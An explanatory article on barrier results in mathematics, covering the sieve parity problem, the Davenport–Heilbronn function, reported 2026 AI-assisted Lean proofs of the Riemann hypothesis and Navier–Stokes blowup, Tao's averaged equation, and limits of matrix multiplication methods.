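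A computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the primes are spread, appeared in November 2026. Before that, the problem had seemed even further out of reach. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had told the same magazine that nobody had proposed a strategy for it that was "even semi-plausible".

### How a sieve counts

Every composite number up to 100 has a prime factor of at most 10, so a sieve can count the primes in this range by removing the multiples of 2, 3, 5 and 7, which number 50, 33, 20 and 14. Subtracting all four counts from 100 gives −17, because a number such as 6 is subtracted twice. Adding back the counts of multiples of 6, 10, 14, 15, 21 and 35, which total 45, and then subtracting the 6 multiples of 30, 42 and 70 leaves 22. These are the number 1 and the 21 primes from 11 to 97.

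For twin primes, the sieve removes n if any of the four primes divides n or n + 2. Up to 100, this leaves 11, 17, 29, 41, 59 and 71, each of which is the smaller of a pair of twin primes.

A sieve uses only the number of multiples of d in the starting set, for various numbers d. The whole numbers up to x include about x/d multiples of d, with a rounding error below 1. For large x, the calculation has so many terms that these errors could add up to more than the answer. Sieve theorists therefore limit the range of d and settle for upper and lower bounds. Viggo Brun used this method in 1920 to prove that there are infinitely many pairs n and n + 2 in which each number has at most nine prime factors.

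### Selberg's example and the parity problem

In the 1940s Atle Selberg found a countermodel that limits all such methods. It uses the number of prime factors, counted with repetition, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Of the numbers from 1 to 100, 49 have an even number of prime factors (including 1, which has none) and 51 have an odd number. The two groups stay nearly equal in size as the range grows.

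The two groups also contain nearly the same number of multiples of each d. Dividing a multiple of d by d always changes its number of prime factors by the same amount, so the multiples of d up to x split almost evenly between the groups for the same reason that the whole numbers up to x/d do. Each group contains about x/(2d) of them, and the errors are too small for a sieve to use.

Yet every prime has an odd number of prime factors, namely one, so all the primes are in the odd group. No sieve calculation can prove from the divisibility counts alone that the odd group contains primes, because the same calculation would also prove that the even group contains primes, and it contains none.

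The same problem weakens upper bounds. The odd group contains all the primes up to x, so a sieve's upper bound must be at least the number of those primes. A typical set containing half the whole numbers has the same divisibility counts, so the sieve gives it the same bound. But that set would contain only half the primes, so the bound is at least twice the true count.

The example adapts to twin primes if we keep only those n for which exactly one of n and n + 2 has an even number of prime factors. This removes all twin primes, since both members of such a pair have one prime factor. Number theorists expect that whether n has an even number of prime factors is unrelated to whether n + 2 does. If so, this step halves every divisibility count, and a sieve cannot detect that the twin primes are gone. But nobody has proved that the two are unrelated, so in this form the parity problem is a conditional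 barrier.

### How close sieves have come

In 1973, Chen Jingrun published the full proof that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 has at most two prime factors. The prime 11 qualifies because 13 is prime, and 13 qualifies because 15 = 3 × 5. The theorem does not show that p + 2 is prime infinitely often, because it would still be true if p + 2 had exactly two prime factors for all but finitely many of these primes.

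A different approach looks for primes that are close together without fixing the distance between them. Researchers take a pattern of several numbers, such as n, n + 2 and n + 6, and try to prove that at least two of them are prime for infinitely many n. They give each n a weight that is larger when the numbers in the pattern have few prime factors, and calculate the weighted average number of primes in the pattern. If the average exceeds 1, some n must give at least two primes.

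Yitang Zhang used a version of this method in 2013 to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Maynard and Terence Tao independently found better weights, and Maynard lowered the bound to 600. The Polymath project lowered it to 246 in 2014, using a pattern of 50 numbers.

The length of the pattern depends on what mathematicians know about primes in sequences with a fixed step, such as 1, 8, 15, 22. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem shows that, on average, primes up to x are spread evenly among the eligible sequences for steps up to about √x. The Elliott–Halberstam conjecture extends this to steps almost as large as x, and its generalized form is a similar statement about many other sets of numbers. If the generalized conjecture is true, a pattern of three numbers is enough. The shortest usable patterns of three span 6, because one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always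 a multiple of 3, and this gives the Polymath project's conditional bound of 6.

Selberg's example explains why the method stops there. A proof that a gap of 2 or 4 occurs infinitely often would have only two candidates to work with at a time. A sieve cannot rule out that exactly one of the two always has an odd number of prime factors, with each being that one half the time. Since a prime has one prime factor, the two would then never both be prime. This cannot happen with three candidates. If each has an odd number of prime factors half the time, then on average 1.5 of them do, so sometimes at least two must. The Polymath argument for this limit is partly heuristic, because it also assumes that whether a number has an odd or even number of prime factors is unrelated to whether nearby numbers do.

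Researchers are still improving what is known about primes in evenly spaced sequences. For averages with weights of a special form, earlier work covered steps up to about x^0.617, well past √x, and in 2025 Alexandru Pascadi extended the range to about x^(5/8). Such results can lower a sieve's upper bound for the number of twin primes, but they do not by themselves give the positive lower bound that the conjecture needs.

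### Primes of the form a² + b⁴

In 1998 John Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec evaded the parity problem for a different set of numbers when they proved that infinitely many primes have the form a² + b⁴, such as 17 = 1² + 2⁴ and 41 = 5² + 2⁴. Only about x^(3/4) whole numbers up to x have this form, so the primes among them are hard to find even without the parity problem.

Alongside the usual divisibility counts, they used bilinear information, which describes how the set is spread over products mn in which both m and n are large. Each number gets the sign +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, so the sign of mn is the sign of m times the sign of n. In Selberg's even group, the signs of m and n must match whenever mn is a member. The divisibility counts could not distinguish this group from a set with no parity bias. Adding up the sign of m times the sign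 of n over all such products does distinguish them, because the total is very large for the even group, while the terms mostly cancel for the unbiased set.

Friedlander and Iwaniec could prove the cancellation because a² + b⁴ factors as (a + b²i)(a − b²i), where i is the square root of −1. Numbers of the form a + bi have their own primes and arithmetic, which gives control over the products. D. R. Heath-Brown used similar structure to find infinitely many primes of the form a³ + 2b³. In 2024 Ben Green and Mehtaab Sawhney proved that infinitely many primes have the form p² + 4q² with p and q both prime. The numbers p + 2 have no comparable factorization, and finding a substitute is the main difficulty in extending the idea to twin primes.

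### A function for which the Riemann hypothesis fails

For a number s greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum of 1/nˢ over all positive whole numbers n. At s = 2 the sum is π²/6, about 1.645. Leonhard Euler discovered that the sum equals a product, now called the Euler product, with one factor, 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), for each prime p. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) illustrates this equality. Multiplying out the factors gives each term 1/nˢ exactly once because each whole number has only one factorization into primes.

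Bernhard Riemann let s be a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part, and extended the zeta function to every value except s = 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis says that every other zero has real part 1/2, which places it on the critical line. A zero with real part β adds a wave of height roughly x^β to the count of primes up to x, so if the hypothesis is true, these waves are as small as they can be.

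A functional equation relates the value of zeta at s to its value at 1 − s, so zeta's nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the critical line. This symmetry does not prove that they lie on the line, since a zero with real part 0.7 could have a partner with real part 0.3. That possibility does not rule out a proof that combines the functional equation with general facts about complex functions.

Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn studied a function in 1936 that rules this out. It is

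f(s) = 1 + ξ/2ˢ − ξ/3ˢ − 1/4ˢ + 0/5ˢ + 1/6ˢ + ξ/7ˢ − …

where ξ is about 0.284 and the numerators 1, ξ, −ξ, −1, 0 repeat forever. The value of ξ gives f a functional equation of the same kind as zeta's. But f has a zero at about 0.8085 + 85.6993i, well away from the critical line, and a partner at about 0.1915 + 85.6993i. An argument that works for every function with such an equation would also put these zeros on the line, so it must be wrong.

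The function f lacks an Euler product, a product over primes. If it had one, its numerator at 6 would be the numerator at 2 times the numerator at 3, which is −ξ², or about −0.08, but it is actually 1.

This barrier does not rule out a proof that uses the exact form of zeta's functional equation, because Hans Hamburger showed in 1921 that, under mild conditions, this form determines zeta up to a constant factor. An Euler product alone is also not enough, since mathematicians have built artificial systems of "primes" whose zeta functions have Euler products and zeros off the critical line. The countermodels therefore suggest that a proof would combine the functional equation with the arithmetic of the actual primes, but they do not show how.

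### The Lean proof of November 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement which says that the zeros stay at least some fixed distance to the left of the line with real part 1. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the proof combined many ideas people had "toyed with", and that he found the result that followed six weeks later "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

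On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of zeta in which the numerators follow a repeating pattern, chosen so that the function still has an Euler product.

Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean proof of about 17 million lines, but no ordinary paper. According to Mint (2026), he wrote that Claude had "far outpaced me" near the end. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he had also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which he later called a joke.

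Lean checks proofs with a small program called a kernel, which tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. As Hindustan Times explains, programmers have written kernels in several languages, and two of them are unlikely to share a bug.

On 21 November two organizations certified that the statement and proof of the Riemann hypothesis were correct. They were the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the Lean language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics. Mint reports that the checkers included two programs, con-leche and con-ron, which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof.

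Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The two statements matched, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This is strong evidence that the theorem is the one Riemann proposed, because the people who wrote the Mathlib statement had no part in the proof.

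The joint certificate covers the original hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, also checked the generalized version (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He compiled all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written kernel then accepted the roughly 1.48 million definitions and results behind them.

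On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a shorter version of the proof, about 76,000 lines long, which also passed independent checks. It needed some new arguments, and Claude wrote all of its code. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reported that no mathematician had read the shorter proof through when it was released.

The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided by December whether to award its million-dollar prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that the institute requires an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Mathematicians were also still checking a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, which Understanding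 AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes as a rival proof written without AI.

### Where the proof uses the primes

The published outlines suggest that Alpöge's proof uses what the Davenport–Heilbronn function lacks. The proof's central estimate concerns a sum over powers of primes. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) gives a simple version, which adds up log p times (y/n − 1) over every prime power n up to a limit y, where p is the prime that n is a power of. It then subtracts the smooth formula y log y − (1 + γ)y, where γ is a constant of about 0.577.

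At y = 10 the sum is about 9.11 and the formula gives about 7.25. The difference is 1.86, and a known constant, log 2π, accounts for 1.84 of it. The zeros of the zeta function produce almost all of the small remainder. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the remainder grows no faster than √y.

The proof proceeds in three stages:

1. Arithmetic arguments give an upper bound only slightly larger than √y for suitable combinations of such sums. The bound holds throughout certain ranges, each running from some number Y to Y^(3/2), with Y as large as one likes.
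2. A zero to the right of the critical line would push the sums above this bound somewhere in those ranges. So there are no zeros to the right of the line.
3. The functional equation reflects the region to the right of the line onto the region to its left. So there are none there either, apart from the zeros the hypothesis already allows.

The Davenport–Heilbronn function f fails at the first stage. The logarithm of an Euler product is a sum with terms only at powers of primes, which is how zeta's zeros control a sum over primes. The logarithm of f also has terms at other numbers, including one at 6 with coefficient 1 + ξ², or about 1.08. So f has no corresponding sum over primes for the proof to bound.

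The comparison is even sharper because f is a combination of two Dirichlet L-functions. One has the repeating numerators 1, i, −i, −1, 0, and the other has the same pattern with i and −i exchanged. Both have Euler products, so Alpöge's theorem puts all their zeros with real part between 0 and 1 on the critical line. The combination has no Euler product, and some of its zeros in that strip lie off the line. A correct proof therefore cannot extend to the combination, and Alpöge's does not.

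The first stage is the difficult one. Alpöge modeled his approach on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, Hindustan Times reports. Stepanov proved an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. His method constructs a nonzero polynomial that vanishes many times over at each point to be counted. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with repetition, so this limits the number of points. Checking for repeated zeros requires derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative.

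Alpöge and Claude replaced the derivatives with a long chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes the central idea as a conflict between how divisible certain objects are and how large they can be. In the simplest case, a positive whole number N divisible by 8, 9 and 5 must be at least 360, so 3 log 2 + 2 log 3 + log 5 is at most log N. This is an upper bound on a weighted sum over primes, the kind the second stage needs.

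Nobody has yet written out the first stage in full in a form that mathematicians have reviewed. Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces its main inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. According to Root.cz, two other accounts run to 1,687 and 1,155 pages, but AI systems did much of the writing and no independent mathematician has reviewed either in full. After a very early look, Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof seems to use the full power of the modern Langlands program, which links number theory and symmetry. Readers can therefore see that the proof uses the primes, but they can't yet tell exactly which of their properties it needs.

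### What this means for twin primes

The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about parity. Some numbers up to x have an even number of prime factors and the rest have an odd number, and the hypothesis is that the difference between the sizes of these two groups grows more slowly than every power of x with an exponent above 1/2. A proof of the hypothesis therefore makes the two groups in Selberg's example even harder for a sieve to distinguish.

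The generalized hypothesis does not by itself improve the bound of 246 either. It controls the primes in individual sequences with steps up to about √x, but the Polymath calculation needs this control only on average, which the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem already provides. For twin primes, mathematicians need to know how the parity of n + 2 behaves when n is prime, which does not follow from a statement about the parity of single numbers.

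## Why energy estimates could not show that fluid flow stays smooth

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move, and engineers use them to forecast weather and design aircraft. For about ninety years nobody could prove that the equations' solutions always stay smooth. In 2014 Terence Tao published an altered version of the equations and used it to show that one common strategy could not supply such a proof. In 2026 mathematicians and an AI company announced proofs that some solutions do not stay smooth.

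### The regularity problem

Let u be the velocity of the fluid at each point and time, p its pressure and ν its viscosity, or internal friction. For a fluid of constant density with no outside force, the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = νΔu − ∇p and ∇ · u = 0.

The first equation is Newton's second law. On the left, ∂u/∂t is the change in velocity at a fixed point, and (u · ∇)u accounts for the fluid carrying its own velocity along. On the right, νΔu is friction, which evens out differences in velocity, and −∇p pushes fluid from high pressure towards low. The second equation means that as much fluid enters every region as leaves it.

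The regularity problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth and fades quickly at large distances must stay smooth forever. The alternative is blowup, in which the speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can do that, so if blowup occurred, the equations would no longer describe a real fluid. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that a smooth flow stays smooth for at least a short time and that a rougher kind of solution lasts forever, according to Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*.

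The Clay Mathematics Institute will award its prize for a proof of any one of four statements. Under statements A and B, flows without an outside force always stay smooth, either in unlimited space or in a pattern that repeats in every direction. Under statements C and D, flows can break down in these two settings, and an outside force is allowed as long as it is smooth.

Attempts to prove smoothness usually start from the energy identity. With ν and the density set to 1, it is

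½∫|u(T,x)|² dx + ∫₀ᵀ∫|∇u(t,x)|² dx dt = ½∫|u(0,x)|² dx.

The first term is the kinetic energy at time T, the second is the energy that friction has removed by then, and the right-hand side is the initial energy. The nonlinear term (u · ∇)u drops out because it moves energy around without changing the total.

Tao (2014), in *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*, describes the obvious next step of combining this identity with estimates, which are upper bounds on the size of the nonlinear term, given the size of u and how sharply u varies in space. If the identity and the estimates together showed that the nonlinear term stays weaker than friction, the flow would stay smooth.

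### Supercriticality

This strategy has a problem at small scales. If u(t, x) solves the equations, so does λu(λ²t, λx) for every positive number λ. If λ = 1,000, every swirl in the new flow is 1,000 times smaller, the fluid moves 1,000 times faster, and everything happens a million times sooner. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of the speed times the volume. The square of the speed is a million times larger and the volume is a billion times smaller, so the energy is 1,000 times smaller. The energy lost to friction falls by the same factor.

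A limit on total energy therefore allows faster and faster motion in smaller and smaller regions. Mathematicians call a quantity supercritical if it shrinks in this way when the flow shrinks. In two dimensions, the area shrinks by only a factor of a million, which exactly offsets the higher speed. Mathematicians have long known that two-dimensional flows stay smooth.

Energy might concentrate in ever smaller regions faster than friction can slow the fluid. Suppose a ball of radius r contains one unit of energy. The fluid then moves at a speed of about r^(−3/2), so it crosses the ball in a time of about r^(5/2), while friction takes about r² to slow it down. For r = 1/1,000, these times are about 0.00000003 and 0.000001, so friction takes about 30 times as long, and the ratio grows as r shrinks. If the energy kept moving into a region half as wide, the crossing times would form a geometric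 series with a finite sum, and the speed would become infinite within that time.

This calculation shows that the energy identity does not prevent energy from concentrating like this, but not that such concentration ever happens. The calculation also explains where the strategy succeeds. Replacing −Δ with a higher power (−Δ)^α artificially strengthens friction, reducing the friction time to about r^(2α). This matches the crossing time at α = 5/4, and the strategy proves smoothness for all α ≥ 5/4. It also works for the true equations if the initial flow is weak enough.

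Experts had long concluded from such scaling arguments that the strategy could not work in general. But the arguments were not a theorem, and Tao noted that people still tried the strategy from time to time.

### How Tao built the averaged equation

Tao turned the scaling argument into a barrier result. The method class contains every proof that uses only the energy identity and upper bounds on the nonlinear term. His countermodel had to be an equation that satisfies the same identity and bounds but has a smooth solution that blows up.

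Write B(u, u) for the nonlinear term after using the pressure to keep the density constant. Tao replaced B with an average of altered copies of itself:

1. Rotate the flow, stretch or shrink it by a limited factor, and adjust the strength of its component waves according to their length and direction.
2. Apply B to two flows altered in this way, then alter the result by similar operations.
3. Average the results over many choices of rotation, stretching and adjustment.

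Each alteration changes the size of a flow by at most a constant factor, and the size of an average is never larger than the average of the sizes. So an estimate for B also holds for the averaged version, perhaps with a larger constant. This may fail for a few extreme ways of measuring size, but researchers rarely use those here because B itself behaves badly under them.

Not every average preserves the energy identity, so Tao chose one that does. His choice also keeps a few useful interactions between motions of different sizes and suppresses the rest.

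To see which interactions he needed, let Xₙ be the strength of the motion at the n-th scale, where a larger n means smaller swirls. A simple "pump" moves energy from the first scale to the second by making X₁ fall at the rate X₁X₂ and X₂ rise at the rate X₁². The total energy ½X₁² + ½X₂² changes at the rate −X₁·X₁X₂ + X₂·X₁², which is zero, so the pump conserves energy.

Nets Katz and Nataša Pavlović had introduced a model of this kind, with pumps linking each scale to the next. Other researchers had proved that a version corresponding to three-dimensional flow does not blow up, at least when all the strengths start at zero or above. Each scale begins passing energy on before it has received all the energy from the scale above, so the energy spreads over many scales and friction removes it.

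Tao solved this by using four strengths at each scale and two more kinds of interaction. In an "amplifier", one motion makes another grow exponentially. In a "rotor", one motion makes energy circulate between two others. He connected these parts like components in an electrical circuit, so that energy stays at one scale and then moves to the next almost all at once. The next scale receives nearly all the energy before it starts passing energy on.

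Each stage leaves behind a copy of the circuit that is 1 + ε times smaller and runs about (1 + ε)^(5/2) times faster, for some small number ε. Tao compared it to a self-replicating machine. He gives ε = 10⁻¹⁰ as small enough for part of the proof. At that value, the machine must copy itself about 69 billion times to shrink by a factor of 1,000. The length of the stages still shrinks geometrically, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. If the first machine is small enough, friction acts too slowly to stop the process.

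Tao wrote in a blog post about the paper that, to his knowledge, this was the first such result in three dimensions for an equation with the energy identity. Earlier models either lacked the identity or needed five or more dimensions. Jin and Zhou later found a much simpler model with the identity (*Finite time blow up for a model of incompressible Navier-Stokes Equations*, 2018), but it also needs at least five dimensions. In five dimensions, shrinking a flow by a factor of 1,000 reduces its energy by a factor of a billion, so a limit on energy restricts small-scale motion even less than in three.

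### What the barrier left open

The barrier does not depend on any unproved assumption. Tao pointed out that he could also make the averaged equation, without friction, conserve momentum, angular momentum and helicity, a measure of how vortex lines twist and link. A proof of smoothness therefore needed a finer property of the true nonlinear term than these extra conservation laws.

Two existing theorems did use finer properties. The first shows that a flow stays smooth as long as the cube of its speed, added up over all space, remains bounded. The rescaling above does not change this total. The proof uses a pointwise bound on the nonlinear term that can fail for the averaged version. The second theorem shows that some strong flows stay smooth if they initially vary slowly in one direction, and its proof relies on the exact algebra of B. Neither theorem covers every smooth initial flow, but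 both show that mathematicians already had methods outside the method class.

Tao's countermodel blocks only proofs of smoothness, not proofs of blowup, whereas the oracles for P versus NP block proofs of either answer. It also suggests how a proof of blowup might go. If someone could build logic gates out of frictionless fluid, perhaps from thin sheets of spinning fluid, they might be able to assemble a self-replicating machine like the one in the averaged equation. Self-replication can arise from simple rules, as people have shown by building replicators in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off depending on their neighbors.

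The main difficulty was designing fluid gates that tolerate small errors. The true equations without friction also conserve helicity and carry vortex lines along with the fluid, which restricts what a gate can do. Tao nevertheless wrote in his post that he now had a plausible mechanism for blowup and was therefore increasingly inclined to believe that it occurs in the true equations, though only for a very small set of initial flows. The barrier by itself was not evidence for blowup, and simulations in 2014 offered little evidence for it in the Navier–Stokes equations.

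### Blowup with an outside force

In September 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released proofs of blowup for three related equations, each with a smooth outside force acting on the fluid. The three are the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without friction, and simpler equations for fluid in a porous material and for flow driven by differences in density.

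Such results are hard to prove because the force must be smooth. Anyone can choose a flow that blows up and use the equations to calculate the force that would produce it, but that force will usually blow up too. Alpöge and Buckmaster extended a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026) outlines that method in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. The method starts with a smooth flow and adds a much finer ripple shortly before the intended blowup time. The ripple must nearly satisfy the equations by itself, so that the force needs only a tiny correction. Repeating this with ever finer ripples produces a flow that blows up while the corrections to the force add up to something smooth.

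Tao (2026) explained in a shorter post that the existing large-scale motion makes each ripple grow exponentially, while the ripple hardly affects the large-scale motion. The amplifier in his averaged equation works in much the same way. Here, though, the outside force can absorb small errors at every stage, whereas Tao's construction had to work without one.

The pair used AI heavily and released the papers before they finished rewriting them, amid a dispute with OpenAI over publication. According to Computational Complexity (2026), Buckmaster said Lean had verified all three results. He held back another result, on a version of the Navier–Stokes equations with weaker friction, because its Lean check was incomplete.

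Hours later, on 8 September, OpenAI announced blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations themselves, again with a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and forms a vortex. The vortex spirals inward and stretches long and thin, and its speed grows without limit while its energy stays finite. Near the blowup, acceleration, pressure, friction and the nonlinear term become very large but cancel so precisely that the force needed to balance them stays smooth. OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs a main flow, corrects it step by step and uses rapid oscillations to deal with the remaining error.

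About 10,000 AI agents worked on the successful attempt and reached a proof 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. Writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours. If the proof is correct, it establishes statements C and D of the prize problem. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

Anders Hansen (2026) argues in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof does not match its written proof. An AI system translated the written proof into Lean, and ambiguities in ordinary mathematical language can make such a translation unfaithful. If Hansen is right, the Lean proof may still prove its own formal statement, but it gives little assurance that the written proof is correct. His criticism alone does not show that either proof is wrong.

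OpenAI's result also bears on the strategy Tao ruled out. A smooth outside force that fades away adds only a limited amount of energy in a finite time, so most arguments from energy and estimates would still work with such a force. The forced equations would then be a second countermodel to those arguments, without any averaging. But they would not settle whether a fluid can blow up with no outside force, the case Tao's paper considers.

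### Blowup without an outside force

On 8 September, OpenAI had also announced a proof of blowup for the Euler equations without an outside force, which nearly 100 agents had produced in about 50 hours. Computational Complexity reports that the company fully formalized its results in Lean. OpenAI notes in its Euler paper that earlier researchers, including Tarek Elgindi, had proved blowup for Euler flows that start with only limited smoothness. In the new theorem, the flow starts with a perfectly smooth velocity that is zero outside a bounded region.

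On 20 November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu released their own proof for the unforced Euler equations, with a Lean version. Tao judged it the most fully digested of the results announced that day and called the written proof human-readable.

The same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force. This is stronger than OpenAI's result. It would also establish C and D, because zero is a smooth force, and it would refute the claim that smooth flows always stay smooth when no outside force acts on them.

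Their proof starts with a numerical approximation to a discretely self-similar flow, one that keeps returning to a smaller, faster copy of itself. They then prove that an exact solution lies close to the approximation. Numerical work can prove that something exists. For example, the square of 1.414 is slightly below 2 and the square of 1.415 is slightly above it, so some number between them has a square of exactly 2. For a fluid, the computer has to bound every rounding error, and the mathematicians have to show that errors of that size cannot destroy the solution. Quanta Magazine traces this approach to a 2013 simulation by Thomas Hou and Guo Luo of a possible Euler blowup inside a cylinder. Similar techniques have since become the main way to attack both the Euler and Navier–Stokes problems.

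The unforced Navier–Stokes result had the least complete public evidence. Its 79-page paper came with a Lean formalization, and Tao thought the overall strategy was clear, although the authors still had to write a proper account. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported soon afterwards that the authors had not yet released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends. Readers therefore could not yet check the whole proof, and no one outside the team had reported confirming that the formal statement matched the real problem.

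### The barrier in hindsight

If the unforced proof is correct, some flows do not stay smooth, which is a simpler reason why energy estimates could not prove that all of them do. Tao's theorem would still be true, but looking for finer properties of the nonlinear term, as Tao suggested, could not have produced a general proof of smoothness either.

Nobody could have inferred this from the countermodel alone, because the Davenport–Heilbronn function is also a countermodel, yet the 2026 proof showed that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

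Tao's other suggestion, that the true equations blow up, looks much better. But none of the 2026 proofs seems to have followed the route he sketched, which involved building logic gates out of fluid. OpenAI used a single collapsing vortex, and Alpöge and Buckmaster used growing ripples in the forced case and a computed flow in the unforced one.

Like Tao's machine, the computed flow repeatedly turns into a smaller, faster copy of itself. But friction probably affects the two differently. Tao's machine passes nearly all its energy to each copy and runs so fast that friction becomes negligible. If the computed flow follows the exact rescaling of the Navier–Stokes equations, friction matters as much at each stage as at the one before, and a copy half as wide has only half the energy.

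The theorems that used finer properties also remain valid, and they now help describe blowup. For instance, the measure based on the cube of the speed must grow without limit in any flow that blows up. Mathematicians proved this hoping to rule blowup out.

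## Limits of known algorithms for matrix multiplication and the travelling salesman problem

Some barrier arguments show how good the results of a working method can get. For fast matrix multiplication, researchers have calculated speeds that certain techniques can never beat. In 2022 a team got past one of these limits by dropping a symmetry that the limit depended on. A barrier for the travelling salesman problem also depended on a symmetry, but researchers showed that the barrier still holds without it.

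### Strassen's seven multiplications

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The product of two n-by-n matrices has n² entries, and the usual method computes each one by multiplying n pairs of numbers and adding the results, which takes n³ multiplications in all. The matrix multiplication exponent, ω, is the lowest exponent of n that the number of arithmetic operations can approach. It is at most 3, because the usual method takes about n³ operations, and at least 2, because any algorithm has to produce n² entries.

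Suppose the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h). The usual method needs eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use seven:

- p₁ = a(f − h)
- p₂ = (a + b)h
- p₃ = (c + d)e
- p₄ = d(g − e)
- p₅ = (a + d)(e + h)
- p₆ = (b − d)(g + h)
- p₇ = (a − c)(e + f)

The top row of the product is p₄ + p₅ + p₆ − p₂ and p₁ + p₂, and the bottom row is p₃ + p₄ and p₁ + p₅ − p₃ − p₇. For example, p₁ + p₂ = af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh, which is the correct top-right entry.

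The formulas never swap the order of two factors, so they still work if a to h are matrices. One can therefore cut each large matrix into four blocks, apply the formulas, and do the same for each smaller product. Doubling n then requires 7 times as many multiplications instead of 8. For n = 1,024 this takes about 282 million multiplications, compared with 1.07 billion for the usual method. In general, the number of multiplications is n to the power log₂ 7, so ω is at most about 2.81. The extra additions do not affect the exponent.

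### The laser method

Later researchers looked for other cheap computations that they could turn into matrix multiplication. They describe each one by a tensor, which records which products of an x and a y add up to each output. Take the q outputs x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀, for i from 1 to q. Computing them directly takes 2q multiplications. But for a small number λ,

(x₀ + λxᵢ)(y₀ + λyᵢ) = x₀y₀ + λ(x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀) + λ²xᵢyᵢ.

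Subtracting x₀y₀ and dividing by λ gives the desired output with an error of λxᵢyᵢ, which can be made as small as one likes. All q outputs use the same x₀y₀, so computing them takes only q + 1 multiplications. Dario Bini showed that allowing such vanishing errors does not change ω.

This tensor combines two simple matrix products: a number times a list of y's, and a list of x's times a number. Nesting many copies of it produces larger matrix products, but they share variables, so they cannot all be used separately. Strassen's laser method, published in 1987, removes some of the products so that the rest share no variables. Li (2026) calculates in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* that about (q + 1)³ᵐ multiplications yield roughly 4ᵐ independent products of matrices with qᵐ rows and columns. A theorem by Arnold Schönhage then implies that 4 × q^ω is at most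 (q + 1)³. For q = 5, this means that 5^ω is at most 54, so ω is below 2.479.

Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd applied a more flexible version of Strassen's laser method to a richer tensor, whose 3q + 3 products take only q + 2 multiplications. Their first analysis gave an upper bound of 2.388 on the exponent of matrix multiplication. They then treated pairs of copies of the tensor as single units, which let some of the small matrix products merge into larger ones, and lowered the bound to 2.376 in 1990. Others analyzed the fourth, eighth and higher powers of the same tensor, but by 2014 the bound had fallen only to about 2.3729.

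### How a barrier becomes a number

In *Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2014), Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall explained why progress had slowed by proving that the existing analysis could not give a bound below 2.3725 for any power of the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor. They also defined a wider class of methods, the "laser method with merging", which allows more ways to combine small matrix products. This class cannot give a bound below 2.3078 when applied to the same tensor.

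Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams defined three even wider classes of methods. The solar method allows variables to be set to zero in any pattern. The galactic method also allows variables to be scaled so that unwanted products vanish in the limit. The universal method allows any linear change of variables, exact or approximate. Alman and Vassilevska Williams proved that the galactic method cannot reach ω = 2 from Coppersmith–Winograd tensors of any size.

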